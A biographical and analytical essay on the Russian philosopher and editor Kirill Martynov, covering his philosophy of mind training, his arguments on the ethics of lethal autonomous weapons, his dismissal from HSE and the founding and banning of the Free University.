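# Kirill Martynov: from philosophy lecturer in Moscow to editor-in-chief of Novaya Gazeta Europe

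## Philosophy training, early political work and teaching, 1998–2020

Kirill Martynov (born 1981) is a Russian philosopher and journalist who edits Novaya Gazeta Europe, a news outlet based in Riga. He left Russia for Latvia in early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2025 a Russian court sentenced him in absentia to six years in prison for organising the work of two banned bodies: Novaya Gazeta Europe and the Free University, a teaching project he co-founded. That November, Russia's financial watchdog added him to its list of "terrorists and extremists" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025).

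Martynov spent most of his earlier career at two Moscow institutions, the Higher School of Economics (HSE) and the independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta. He taught at HSE, a state university founded after the Soviet period, from 2007 until it dismissed him in August 2020. In *I don't care much about the future of this state*, published by the Norwegian university newspaper Universitetsavisa, he described HSE as the best and most liberal university in Russia, partly because it had no Soviet past. Former journalists of the daily Komsomolskaya Pravda founded Novaya Gazeta in 1993. It became known for reporting on corruption and the wars in Chechnya, and several of its journalists, including Anna Politkovskaya, died for their work. Its long-serving editor, Dmitry Muratov, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The paper suspended publication in March 2022 and closed permanently on 9 November 2026.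 Journalists who had left the paper and Russia set up Novaya Gazeta Europe, a separate organisation, in April 2022.

The Russian state gives the status of "foreign agent" to people and organisations that it says are under foreign influence. They must label what they publish and face other restrictions. Martynov received the status on 2 September 2022, as his newspaper announced in *Editor-in-chief of Novaya Gazeta. Europe Kirill Martynov declared 'foreign agent'* (2022). In May 2023 a Moscow court fined him 30,000 roubles over an unlabelled post on the social network VKontakte. Justice for Journalists' *Kirill Martynov* dates the post to February 2022, more than six months before he had the status, so either the date is wrong or the court applied the labelling rule retroactively. The state can also ban a body outright as an "undesirable organisation", which makes taking part in its work an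 offence. Martynov told Universitetsavisa that, for the Free University, this means the authorities can prosecute students merely for attending a lecture, and staff have to hide students' names.

### Moscow State University and Daniel Dennett

Martynov comes from Kemerovo, an industrial city in Siberia, where he finished school in 1998. He graduated from the Faculty of Philosophy of Moscow State University in 2003, specializing in ontology and theory of knowledge, the study of what exists and how we can know it. He also holds a Candidate of Sciences degree, a Russian research degree usually translated as a PhD in English-language biographies. His first subject was the analytic philosophy of mind, and he has called the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) the "hero" of his thesis.

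In *Philosophy of Mind*, Ivanov (2018) defines the field as the study of the mental in its relation to the body and the world, which distinguishes it from the natural sciences that also deal with mental life. Analytic philosophy of mind belongs to a tradition, strongest in English-speaking countries, that closely examines arguments and language.

Dennett was a materialist who thought that the mind is a matter of what the brain does, with no soul or other non-physical ingredient. His long-running opponent John Searle was a materialist too. Parpara (2019), in *The Polemic between J. Searle and D. Dennett on the Nature of Consciousness*, attributes their disagreement to reductionism, which Dennett accepted and Searle did not. Searle held that the felt quality of an experience is a real feature of the brain that no description from outside can capture. Dennett replied that once science has accounted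 for everything a person can notice, report and do, no further feeling remains to explain. His critics have always said that this explains consciousness away.

Dennett treated belief similarly. It is far easier to predict a chess program's next move by treating the program as if it wanted to win and knew the rules than by following the current through its circuits. He called this strategy the intentional stance, and held that having beliefs is simply being a system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts. On consciousness, he argued that many processes in the brain run side by side and revise one another's results, with no central place where everything comes together for an inner spectator. Some of those results gain enough influence over speech, memory and action to count as conscious, though there need be no exact moment when they do.

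On this view there is no inner owner of experience either. Dennett described the self as a "centre of narrative gravity". An object's centre of gravity is essential for working out when it will tip over, but is not one of its parts. The self is a similar abstraction, the point around which the stories people tell about themselves cohere. In *The Narrative Self in Daniel Dennett's Philosophy of Mind*, Onegin argues that the idea in effect removed the old problem of tying the "I" to a physical substrate, though he also finds contradictions in it.

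This was an unusual choice for a Russian student. Martynov says that the field was not popular in the country at the time, which is plausible given that Soviet departments had taught Marxism-Leninism and treated most modern Western schools as "bourgeois philosophy". Other evidence is thin. In *Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Mind*, Gasparov and Levin introduced a Russian journal's special issue on the subject as the journal's first experiment of its kind, but that may reflect the journal's habits as much as the state of the field. Dennett's work introduced Martynov to the question of what it would take for a machine to have a mind, well before he wrote about the ethics of autonomous machines.

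### Work close to the Kremlin

Martynov also appears to have worked for several organisations on the Russian government's side. Much of the public information about this comes from Lyubava Malysheva's February 2017 article for Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The article links him to the Foundation for Effective Politics, as press secretary to the Federal Agency for Youth Affairs, and as coordinator to a club of the ruling party, United Russia. A separate biographical profile also mentions the foundation, so that job is somewhat better supported than the other two. The dates of all three are unclear.

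Gleb Pavlovsky, a Soviet-era dissident who had served a term of internal exile in the 1980s, co-founded the foundation in 1995. It worked on the presidential campaigns of both Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin, according to DW's *Putin's former 'political technologist' Gleb Pavlovsky dies* (2023). According to *Gleb Pavlovsky, political scientist and former Putin's campaign strategist, dies at 71* (2023), an obituary in Martynov's own newspaper, Novaya Gazeta Europe, the foundation was in charge of Putin's 2000 campaign and designed the later state ideology, including the concept of "sovereign democracy". Pavlovsky lost his presidential contracts in 2011 and became a critic of the Kremlin. Late in life he spoke of his responsibility, as a Russian citizen, for the war against Ukraine. It is unknown what Martynov did at the foundation, and a junior post there would be little evidence that he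 influenced any of this.

The youth agency was more clearly political. Vasily Yakemenko, who headed it for years, was the founder of Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement. The Moscow Times' *Nashi Founder Yakemenko Leaves Youth Affairs Post* describes Nashi as known for hounding opposition leaders. It is uncertain whether Martynov was at the agency during Yakemenko's tenure.

According to Malysheva's article and a 2020 profile by Igor Denisov on the website 24smi, Martynov started a community called "Young Patriots" in 2004 on LiveJournal, then a popular blogging platform in Russia, and wrote there in favour of annexing Crimea, ten years before Russia did so. Denisov may have taken this from Malysheva.

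None of this appears in the short biographies of Martynov on the websites of an American research institute (Wilson Center's *Kirill Martynov*) and a conference (Sched's *Kirill Martynov*), or in the account of his career he gave Universitetsavisa, which begins with philosophy and moves straight to the university. His reasons for changing his mind therefore remain unclear. The timing is a little clearer. In 2014, the year of the annexation, he became politics editor at Novaya Gazeta, one of the Kremlin's best-known critics in the Russian press.

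### Teaching at the Higher School of Economics

From 2003 to 2007 Martynov was an assistant in philosophy and psychology at Moscow Polytechnic University. HSE hired him as a senior lecturer in 2007 and later promoted him. The Wilson Center biography lists him as an assistant professor and the Sched biography as an associate professor, probably because the Russian rank of *dotsent* has no exact English counterpart. At various times he also taught at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, a state academy that trains officials, and edited an opinion website, mnenia.ru.

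At HSE his interests shifted from the mind to politics. He told Universitetsavisa that his courses were mostly about political philosophy, covering equality, democracy and justice, with particular attention to twentieth-century authors such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, gifted or not, or what faith they would hold. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody could tilt the rules in their own favour. Rawls argued that people would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then demand fair equality of opportunity and allow only those economic inequalities that are to the greatest benefit of the worst off. On this view, a surgeon may earn more than a porter if the arrangement leaves the people at the bottom better off than any alternative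 would.

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that justice depends on how people came by what they have, not on how shares turn out. If they acquired it without wronging anyone, or received it through free exchange or gift, they are entitled to it, however unequal the result. His illustration starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks fair. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. To restore the original pattern, the state would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the proceeds away, and Nozick thought both wrong. He would allow only a minimal state, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. A defender of Rawls can answer that the example assumes, without proving it, that the fans owned their money free of any claim by others, including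 taxes. The two sides disagree about whether property rights come before the rules of a just society or depend on them.

Students seem to have liked Martynov's teaching. HSE students vote each year for their best teachers, and the university's staff page for Martynov listed the award for 2011, 2013, 2014 and every year from 2016 to 2019. The Faculty of Philosophy's 2014 list in HSE's *Students' Choice* (2014) does not include him. The likeliest explanation is that students in other faculties voted for him. Philosophers at HSE did much of their teaching outside their own small faculty. In HSE News Service's *Philosophy Is a Form of Rational Activity*, the logician Viktor Gorbatov, who won the vote among economics and psychology students, describes himself as one of the lecturers who work "for export".

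### "Philosophy as an Insult"

Martynov had been at HSE for seven years when he published *Philosophy as an Insult* (2014) in the journal Otechestvennye zapiski. The essay shows him as a learned, rude writer who liked to joke at his own profession's expense. He begins by saying that culture keeps philosophy in a museum of things that once belonged to dead classic authors. The powerful never deny its worth, he writes, but they expect a philosopher to be something between a school official in charge of morals and a court singer. In his account, Socrates' representative on earth is now a *dotsent* who has not changed his jacket in years, lectures to five people who happened to turn up, and wonders how to get extra hours without attracting the management's attention. Martynov says he wants a serious talk with this "brother".

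He argues that philosophy is possible only as an insult. He sees it as a Western institution for destroying *doxa*, the Greek word for common opinion, so genuine philosophy will offend the public that holds those opinions. In his view, philosophy would end if philosophers' thoughts became pleasant to the crowd, or even to other philosophers.

For him, the purest case is the Cynics, the ancient Greek school of Diogenes. They sought happiness in self-sufficiency, which meant not depending on the state, family, property or reputation. Dependence on other people's prejudices is the deepest kind, because it shapes how people see themselves. Martynov says people can escape it by refuting the prejudices through their actions, showing how arbitrary they are. This is why the Cynics behaved indecently in public. When Crates and his wife Hipparchia lived as beggars and had sex in the street, the scandal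 drew everyone's attention, and they introduced a more radical idea less noticeably, that a woman was a man's equal. Martynov adds that Lenin did something comparable in Russia, except that the Cynics did not resort to violence.

He says that philosophers also insult each other, and cites Aristotle, who opened his *Metaphysics* by finding all his predecessors in error. In his view, each new thinker has to reject earlier ones in this way. Calling philosophers ugly, poor or stupid is ineffective because they are not supposed to care. It is more effective to say that they do not think at all and that their work is unintelligible, as Schopenhauer said of Hegel and Rudolf Carnap of Heidegger.

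Martynov calls his thesis an axiom, and he illustrates it more than he defends it. He says Kant insults the public by telling people to use their own minds and then publishing *Critiques* too hard for most of them, and that medieval theology insults by declaring God beyond the reach of thought. If difficulty and humility are both insults, it is hard to see what could count against the thesis. The essay also conflates contempt with disturbing people's beliefs, though Schopenhauer's contempt for Hegel disturbs no ordinary citizen's beliefs.

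On the sharper last page, about Russia, Martynov complains that academic philosophers there no longer shock anyone. He says they open their dissertations by praising their predecessors, where Aristotle would have refuted them, and save their insults for one another's translations. He finds exceptions only at the margins. One is the philosopher Eduard Nadtochy, who once called Martynov a "condom philosopher", meaning someone who smothers every dangerous thought for the sake of good intentions. The other is Nadezhda Tolokonnikova of the punk group Pussy Riot, who went to prison for a protest performance in a Moscow cathedral and whose prison correspondence with the philosopher Slavoj Žižek had just come out in London. Martynov does not mention that in 2013, after the performance, Russia made it a crime to insult believers' religious feelings. He writes that Tolokonnikova has probably carried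 on the tradition of the Cynics, and that anyone who wants to know who does philosophy in Russia now has the answer.

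## Writing on machine ethics and autonomous weapons, 2017–2019

A few years after *Philosophy as an Insult*, Martynov began to speak and write about autonomous machines. His earliest known statement on the subject is a lecture at a conference on the ethics of technology. Long extracts appear in HSE University's *Ethics 2.0*, and the website Theories and Practices published the full text. The HSE page has no date, but its number on the university's site is just below that of a set of New Year forecasts for 2017, so Martynov probably gave the lecture in late 2016.

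He began with the mobile internet. Any teenager can now reach the sum of human knowledge from a pocket, he said, yet people behave as though this had always been so. He then turned to machines that can act in a complex environment, which he thought mass culture led people to misunderstand. He had googled "war machines" and got more than 60 million results, and he complained that talk about the future always comes back to *The Terminator*. The number of search results is weak evidence for this, since the phrase also covers tanks and catapults, but he had a point about the press. Dombrovszki (2021) notes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that newspapers usually call autonomous weapons "killer robots" and illustrate them with a frightening science-fiction machine. Martynov added that people now had a second scenario, in which machines take everyone's jobs. He said all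 this distracts from the real problems.

Martynov took his example of a real problem from *Homo Deus*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Until now only people have acted in history, as soldiers, voters and economic agents. Harari expects other systems to join them and make decisions that change society. People would then have to give up the belief that only humans can be subjects, meaning beings who decide and act. Martynov called this much more serious than "primitive fantasies" about a war with machines.

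Martynov describes a danger that people will lose influence, without anyone attacking them, if software takes over enough of the decisions they once made, such as a bank clerk's decision to refuse a loan. He treats job loss as a distraction from this danger, but it may be one of its causes. In Harari's book, ordinary people stand to lose their political importance partly because armies and economies stop needing them, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them.

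The New Year forecasts include one on the same subject, published by HSE University and written by an associate professor at its School of Philosophy. The author may well be Martynov, who held that rank, but this is unconfirmed. The author describes ethics as an engineering problem, because someone now has to decide which principles to build into machines. In the main example, a self-driving car can either keep to its route, with an 80 percent probability of killing a pedestrian who broke the rules, or accept a 30 percent risk of severely injuring its innocent passengers. The author thinks a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, should "definitely" risk the passengers, while other ethical systems allow other options.

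"Definitely" is a little strong. With four passengers, the choice is between 0.8 expected deaths and 1.2 expected severe injuries, so a utilitarian would risk the passengers only if a death is more than one and a half times as bad as a severe injury. Most people would agree that it is. With twenty passengers in a bus, however, a death would have to be more than seven and a half times as bad. The author also expects owners to choose their robots' ethics before long, which would make ethics a market product. Buyers could then pick a car that always protects its occupants, without pedestrians having any say.

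### Kant and military robots

*Ethics of Autonomous Machines: Deontology and Military Robots* (2019), Martynov's main work in this field, also contrasts utilitarianism with Kant's ethics throughout. The sixteen-page article, published in the Russian philosophy journal Logos, is about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

Martynov regards autonomous weapons as an inevitable stage in modern warfare because he thinks they will give an army a critical advantage. The usual argument is that an army that needs a person to approve every shot will be slower than one that does not, and helpless when the enemy jams its radio links. Once one army had autonomous weapons, its rivals would have to adopt them or lose. States have sometimes given up weapons. They agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them much, and nearly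 all have renounced chemical weapons. But neither weapon was expected to decide a war, so these bans are weak evidence of whether states would give up one that was.

People were already calling for a ban when Martynov wrote. Human Rights Watch had proposed one in 2012, as Dombrovszki recounts. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the laser ban. They asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a new treaty.

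Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, so they can defend military robots fairly easily. Martynov allows that "non-human combat" may be permissible if it keeps the number of human victims to a minimum. When a robot is destroyed in place of a soldier, the loss is financial. Robots might also spare people on the other side, because a machine feels no fear or wish for revenge. In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) ask whether such weapons could make war more ethical, particularly those that decide only within the bounds of an ethical code. Much depends on whether software can tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is reaching for a gun, a distinction that people also find hard to make.

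Martynov then turns to deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong in themselves, whatever their results. For Kant, its main source, a moral agent is someone who can step back from an impulse, ask whether everyone could act on the same principle, and act on the answer. A soldier aiming at a person can do this and hold his fire, and others can blame him if he does not. A robot matches what its sensors detect to a category and fires. Martynov suggests that ethics may be impossible without a moral agent of Kant's kind. If so, Kant's view can explain the common intuition that it matters a great deal whether a person or a machine decides to kill someone.

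Benossi and Bernecker likewise argue in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* that robots cannot meet Kant's standards for moral agency. Dennett, the central figure in Martynov's thesis, thought that humans have no inner self making their decisions either, which would make it harder to draw a line between humans and robots.

If the missing decision is what makes robots wrong, then landmines and artillery shells fired at a map reference are also wrong, because nobody decides on their victims either. Many people accept this about mines, and most countries have banned the anti-personnel kind, but few say it about artillery. Another objection is that a person does decide, because a commander sends the robot out. Some philosophers think this decision is itself the wrong, because the commander disrespects enemy soldiers by leaving their deaths to a machine. Lawyers face the related question of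 who should answer for the unlawful use of such weapons, and Evseev (2025) reviews the main views in *Artificial Intelligence and International Crimes*.

Martynov next compares robots with animals, seeing both as borderline agents on the edges of moral communities. He uses the debate about animal rights to show how Kant's ethics deals with non-humans. Kant thought that people have no duties to animals themselves, because animals cannot reason about principles. He still condemned cruelty to them, because a man who shoots his faithful dog when it can no longer work damages his own capacity for sympathy, which he needs in dealing with people.

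Similarly, using robots may morally damage the people who use them, even if nobody can wrong a robot or sensibly blame one. A government may order killing more readily if it never has to ask a person to do it. The comparison with animals is weaker in other respects. Philosophers mostly argue about how people may treat animals, but the problem with military robots is the harm they do to people. Animals can also suffer, which is why many philosophers, including some Kantians, now reject Kant's view that we owe them nothing directly. There was no comparable reason to think that the robots of 2019 could suffer.

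### Winning without killing

The most unusual part of the article is the hypothesis that "robots would not need to kill anyone to defeat the enemy". One reason to believe it is that soldiers shoot partly to stay alive, whereas an army that can accept losing a machine could send it up to an armed man to take his weapon.

Martynov thinks this would remove two limits on war. Armies are supposed to spare non-combatants largely because attacks kill them, so if attacks kill nobody, an army has no obvious reason to leave them alone. Deaths also push governments towards peace, and a war without deaths would remove that pressure. War would then start to resemble police work, which covers everyone in a territory and has no set end. People in a decent state can at least hold its police to account through courts and elections, but people under the control of an invader's robots could not do the same.

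Martynov therefore concludes that the main problem with lethal autonomous weapons is their autonomy rather than their power to kill. This view is unusual. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, describes an emerging distinction between potentially benevolent civilian machines, such as aircraft that deliver medicines, and potentially malevolent military machines that kill. A robot army that never kills would not fit well into either group.

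The hypothesis is speculative, and war has not developed that way since. In Ukraine, drones, mostly with human pilots, have become a leading cause of death and injury. Capturing people is also harder than blowing them up, and an army facing lethal machines may see little point in restraint.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Some invented figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose a country invades a neighbour of two million people. If it sends soldiers, 10,000 people die within a year, the losses become unpopular at home, and the army withdraws. If it sends robots that only disarm and detain, nobody dies, but nobody at home minds the war either, so the robots stay for twenty years, enforcing curfews and arresting protesters. A count of deaths favours the robots, but it leaves out the two million people who have lost control of their country for twenty years.

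Martynov writes that the utilitarian analysis overlooks consequences of this kind. That is true if the analysis counts only deaths, but utilitarians have no reason to limit it that way. Bentham wanted to count every pleasure and pain, including distant ones. Suppose each death in the soldiers' war takes 40 years of life, or 400,000 years in all. The occupation covers 40 million person-years. If it makes each of those years 1 percent worse, the loss is also equivalent to 400,000 years, and if it does more harm than that, the robots are the worse choice. A utilitarian who included the harm of occupation would oppose them for much the same reason as Martynov.

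Over a longer period, lethal robots could even increase the number of deaths. If they cut the toll of a war from 10,000 to 3,000 but make governments willing to fight four times as often, the total rises to 12,000. Some philosophers instead expect such weapons to lead to fewer and less deadly wars. There is not yet enough evidence to say who is right.

Martynov could reply that nobody knows the real figures. He calls the risks unpredictable, and the result certainly depends heavily on the figures chosen. If the chance of a long occupation is one in fifty, the occupation has to make life 50 percent worse, instead of 1 percent, before the robots come out as the worse option. But his own argument is also a forecast, so the uncertainty weakens it too. A Kantian could object without a forecast, on the grounds that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, but that would not help Martynov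 against robots that never kill.

A different Kantian objection would be a firmer basis for Martynov's conclusion than the charge that utilitarians overlook consequences. Suppose the people under occupation get used to the robots and live as comfortably as before. A utilitarian then has little to complain about, but a Kantian can still say that the invader rules them by force, gives them no say and treats them as things to manage. No sum of welfare includes this.

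It is also debatable whether autonomy is the main problem, since remote-controlled robots that never killed would weaken the same limits on war. But they would need far more people. The invader in the example needs 20,000 robots, one for every hundred inhabitants. With one operator per robot in each of three shifts, that requires 60,000 people, any of whom might quit, talk to a journalist or refuse an order. Autonomous robots might need only a few hundred supervisors. Martynov's conclusion is most convincing if autonomy matters because it would let a government use force on a whole population with the cooperation of very few people.

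### Statements on AI since 2019

Martynov returned to Kant in 2022, in a class about the war, but he does not seem to have continued his work on machines. No statement by him on AI dated between 2023 and 2026 is readily available in Russian or English. He may have mentioned the subject in passing in "Terrible News", the Novaya Gazeta Europe series in which he comments on the news every Saturday. The title of his commentary for 31 January 2026 is about the state's search for war money in the most ruinous human passions, not AI.

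In 2024 the Free University offered a course called *Introduction to Classical and Digital Ethics*. Its main idea is that digital ethics is more than a branch of applied ethics, partly because people do things in virtual spaces that need their own ethical assessment, and partly because the distance between human and machine actions is shrinking, which calls for broader concepts of freedom and responsibility. Martynov said something similar in "Ethics 2.0", but it is unclear whether he had any part in the course.

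## Political editor, dismissal from HSE and the Free University

By the time *Ethics of Autonomous Machines* came out in 2019, Martynov had been politics editor of Novaya Gazeta for five years and was also a deputy to its editor-in-chief, Dmitry Muratov. The Wilson Center says he became a deputy in 2017, while Sched lists him as first deputy from 2019. Both may be right, since a Russian newspaper can have several deputy editors, with the first deputy ranking above the others.

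In the spring of 2019 Martynov publicly supported journalists at the business daily Kommersant after the paper forced out two political reporters over an article about a possible change of speaker in the upper house of parliament. Management said the two had broken editorial standards, but eleven colleagues on the politics desk saw outside pressure and resigned in protest. A year later Martynov was in a similar dispute with his own employer, which cited internal reasons, though staff suspected political ones.

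In January 2021, when supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny were protesting, the broadcaster Current Time asked Martynov whether such rallies threatened the authorities. He said that nothing was left of the love that followed Crimea, apparently meaning the surge in Putin's popularity after the annexation. If the reports about "Young Patriots" are right, Martynov had once called for that annexation himself. But his remark was about how other Russians felt, so it does not show when or why his own view changed.

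### The loss of his post at HSE

For six years Martynov ran the political coverage of an opposition newspaper while teaching at HSE, a state university. The university evidently tolerated this, and his problems there began only after the summer of 2019, when Muscovites protested because the authorities had kept independent candidates out of the city council election.

*The Decline of HSE* (Sorokina, 2022) describes several cases from that period. The political scientist Alexander Kynev said that HSE had closed his course and let his contract lapse for political reasons. Yegor Zhukov, a politics student who had joined the protests, received a three-year suspended sentence for extremism and said that university staff had pressed him to keep quiet. In the autumn an HSE ethics commission told the philologist Hasan Huseynov to apologise for a Facebook post in which he had called the Russian now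 spoken in Russia a "cesspool" language. He refused. According to Meduza's *Moscow's Higher School of Economics shuts down student journal for critical article* (2019), HSE stripped the student journal Doxa of its official status in December over an article criticising the rector of another university, who had run for office with government support.

HSE also restricted political speech. Novaya Gazeta Europe describes an ethics code that in effect banned staff from speaking about politics. Bloomberg's *Putin Critics Ousted From Elite University Set Up 'Free' Rival* (2020) describes a narrower 2020 rule against expressing political views in a way that could show a public link with the university. Bloomberg's account fits better with what HSE asked of Martynov.

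HSE's rector, Yaroslav Kuzminov, defended the principle in an undated message to staff and students, *Protect Our University. And Stay Safe*. He argued that a university should not be a platform for political struggle, and that this was a key guarantee of academic freedom. The argument has some merit, because a university that the government regards as an opponent may soon have no freedom left for anyone, including people whose work has nothing to do with politics. But HSE itself took a political position in March 2022, when Kuzminov's successor signed an open letter of university heads in support of the war against Ukraine.

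Martynov's own case began with Facebook. He told Universitetsavisa that he had posted speeches by Putin with his comments, and that someone had accused him of breaking ethical rules. The administration told him to delete either the posts or every mention of the university on his profile. He complied, apparently by removing the mentions. Some months later, during a Zoom conference, he received an email saying that his job was over. The news became public on 11 August 2020.

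The official reason was a cut in philosophy courses as part of a reorganisation. The logician Viktor Gorbatov, who lost his job at the same time, described the process in an interview with ReForum, *Viktor Gorbatov*. HSE dissolved several old schools, including the School of Philosophy, to form larger ones. About 80 percent of the staff concerned received dismissal letters, and the rest had annual contracts that ran out on 1 September. HSE then offered some of them teaching jobs in the new structure, but it offered Gorbatov lesser posts, such as dormitory administrator.

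HSE denied any political motive. It also pointed to the dismissed lecturers' thin publication records, according to Dubrovsky, then an associate professor there. In an interview for Bozhovich's *Why do professors leave the Higher School of Economics?* (2020), Martynov partly conceded this point about himself, saying he was not a big researcher and HSE could fire him for barely publishing. But he thought the explanation failed for Huseynov and the constitutional lawyer Elena Lukyanova, whom he called stars in their fields. Falling demand is a weaker explanation for his own dismissal. He said many students had chosen his philosophy class in the previous four or five years, and they had voted him one of HSE's best teachers every year since 2016.

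A real reorganisation can also have a political motive. If a university ends nearly everyone's contract and then decides whom to take back, it never has to give a reason for leaving anyone out. Gorbatov said colleagues had hinted to him that the administration was unhappy about his Facebook posts and the open letters he signed, but he also said a political motive was "impossible to prove". He had heard of a list of untrustworthy staff, though nobody had seen it in writing, and HSE denied having one.

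Sorokina reports that HSE dissolved its department of constitutional law in 2020 after members appeared to criticise the amendments that allow Putin to stay in power until 2036. Lukyanova was one of the critics who lost their jobs. Among the dismissed philosophers, Gorbatov named Martynov, a vice-president of the independent union University Solidarity, and a researcher from the Anti-University project.

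However, Gorbatov also said that only the people who had spoken publicly about leaving were known by name. Outspoken people are more likely to do that, so critics may be overrepresented among the known cases. About 15 of the school's roughly 70 philosophers lost their jobs, including four fairly visible people, Gorbatov and the three colleagues he named. If the school had ten such people, about two would be expected among the 15 by chance, and if it had twenty, about four. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether visible philosophers were more likely than others to lose their jobs.

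The strongest evidence about Martynov himself is the demand over Facebook, because it would mean that HSE's managers had objected to his political speech months before they dismissed him. However, this evidence rests on his own account, given three years later. Politics probably had some influence on the choice of whom to keep, but it is impossible to say whether he would have kept his job if he had never written about Putin.

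The published counts of the dismissed differ mostly because they cover different groups. Gorbatov counts 15 in philosophy only, Dubrovsky more than twenty in the whole Faculty of Humanities, and Novaya Gazeta Europe 28 across the university in 2020. Sorokina's "at least nine" for philosophy and cultural studies is a minimum, and the ten colleagues Martynov mentioned to Universitetsavisa may be the ones he knew about. Bloomberg's "several dozen" is the outlier, perhaps because it covers all departures, including resignations.

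### Founding the Free University

The Free University followed within weeks. The Village named four founders in August 2020: Martynov, Viktor and Yulia Gorbatov, and Lukyanova. Huseynov was a fifth founder. Martynov told Bozhovich that Huseynov had led the project at first but could not tell anyone because of other obligations.

The founders wrote in their manifesto that if the university could no longer be free, there had to be a new free university, and that the university and the state were now parting ways. They wanted to free teachers from "administrative diktat" and thought the pandemic had shown them how. Martynov told Dubrovsky how absurd it was to teach from his kitchen in sweatpants while filling in reports and promising not to comment on "acute social topics". He reasoned that if lecturers could reach their students without the administration, they could do without it altogether.

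The name recalls the Free University of Berlin, which students and scholars founded in West Berlin after the war because the old university was in the Soviet sector. Dubrovsky mentions a closer Russian precedent, the Jewish People's University in Moscow, another unofficial school, where mathematicians taught Jews whom Soviet universities had turned away because of state antisemitism.

When Bozhovich asked how a university could do without a building, Martynov borrowed a story from the English philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A foreigner visiting Oxford sees the library, the lecture halls and the dormitories, then asks where the university is. Ryle meant that the university is the way all these things work together, and that people make the same mistake when they look for a mind apart from what a person does. Martynov took the story to mean that a university appears once people are learning together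 and feel that they belong to a common project. Ryle never suggested that a university could do without its library. Martynov did have an offer of premises from the owner of a Moscow bar, who had written to him that it was practically empty in the mornings.

The university opened in September 2020 with 19 courses. One of them, on film directing, had been due to run in a master's programme at HSE. HSE had cancelled it, saying that too few students had enrolled, but Zhukov, who had enrolled, believed that HSE did so to keep him out.

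Martynov wanted most teaching to take place in seminars of up to 15 people, with homework and perhaps a final exam or paper. Students who did well would get a letter of recommendation. With 15 people each, 19 courses would have room for 285 students, but Bloomberg reported that about 500 of the 5,500 applicants had started by October. Either the founders had added courses or many groups were larger than planned. Dubrovsky gives a limit of 20 to 25 students per group, set by the online platform.

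The Free University had no licence, which Russian law requires for providing educational services, and Martynov did not expect the state ever to grant one. It therefore charged no fees, and he argued that this made its classes legally just home seminars. Attending them did not exempt students from military service, so young men still needed a place at an ordinary university.

Nobody was paying the teachers either. Martynov joked about rumours that the Zimin family, Russian philanthropists who had made their money in telecoms, would fly in by helicopter with the cash. The Zimin Foundation's *Free University* page now presents the university as one of its projects. At the time, Martynov planned to spend the last 7,000 roubles of his HSE salary on advertising the Free University on VKontakte.

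### The disagreement over diplomas

Martynov and Huseynov wanted different futures for the university. Huseynov thought that professors everywhere, including in western Europe, were worn out by paperwork and short contracts. He wanted an international cooperative by 2030 that would need no degrees, where teachers ran their own affairs and teachers and students chose each other.

Martynov liked the idea but thought it suited countries where many universities already competed for students. He wanted graduates from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and elsewhere to receive EU-recognised bachelor's degrees in 2030. He also hoped the university could operate in Russia again by then.

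He exaggerated when he said that Russia had no non-state universities. The European University at St Petersburg and the Moscow School of Social and Economic Sciences (Shaninka) were both private and well regarded. But the state had for a time taken away the European University's licence and Shaninka's accreditation, which supports his broader point that a private university in Russia could not count on staying independent.

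### War and the "undesirable" designation

Martynov still had minor posts at two Russian universities when Russia invaded Ukraine, and the invasion ended that work. Two days after it began, he taught a class on Kant's ethics in which every example was about the war. He told Universitetsavisa that administrative staff reported him, and he lost his job the next day. He left the country a few days later.

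The war brought the Free University more teachers. Times Higher Education's *Scholars scattered by Ukraine war turn to virtual universities* (2022) put their number at about 30 in April 2022. By autumn the university had a few hundred teachers and was offering a record 72 courses, from evolutionary biology to human rights, according to the regional news site Dovod. Anyone who wanted to teach submitted a course, and colleagues in a related field decided whether to accept it. If the university had no one qualified to judge, it looked for outside reviewers. Each teacher then decided how many students to take and usually chose them based on their letters of motivation.

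Russia's prosecutor general declared the Free University "undesirable" at the end of March 2023. OVD-Info's *Free University* gives the date as 30 March, while Times Higher Education's *Moscow's Free University, branded 'undesirable' by Kremlin, closes doors* (2023) gives 31 March, when the decision probably became public. Prosecutors accused the university of teaching students a lasting hostility to Russia and imposing an "ultraliberal" model of European democracy on them. They also accused some of its members of questioning Russia's territorial integrity, a charge Russian officials often make against people who regard Crimea as Ukrainian. Bard College, an American institution, was already on the list of "undesirable" organisations, but Martynov said the Free University was the first educational institution on it founded by Russian teachers.

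A columnist explained in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Citizens, let the ignorance wash over you* (2023) that taking part in the university's work now carried an administrative penalty the first time and could lead to a criminal case the second time. In its statement on the designation, the university's Academic Council said the safety of students and teachers was its first priority, suspended work in Russia and promised to develop the university abroad.

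The Free University continued to operate, although Bronnikov (2023) wrote in *How European universities can counter Russia's intellectual isolation* that it had ceased to. In an interview for T-invariant's *Free university cannot be deemed «undesirable»*, Martynov said he expected to recruit students again in September, though less openly. He imagined many small projects under different names, in which teachers would "somehow miraculously" find good students and never mention the Free University.

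That autumn he told Universitetsavisa that the university was running about 55 courses for students, including people in Russia, and keeping their names hidden. He said it had a community of up to 200 teachers and that more than 10,000 students had taken courses in three years.

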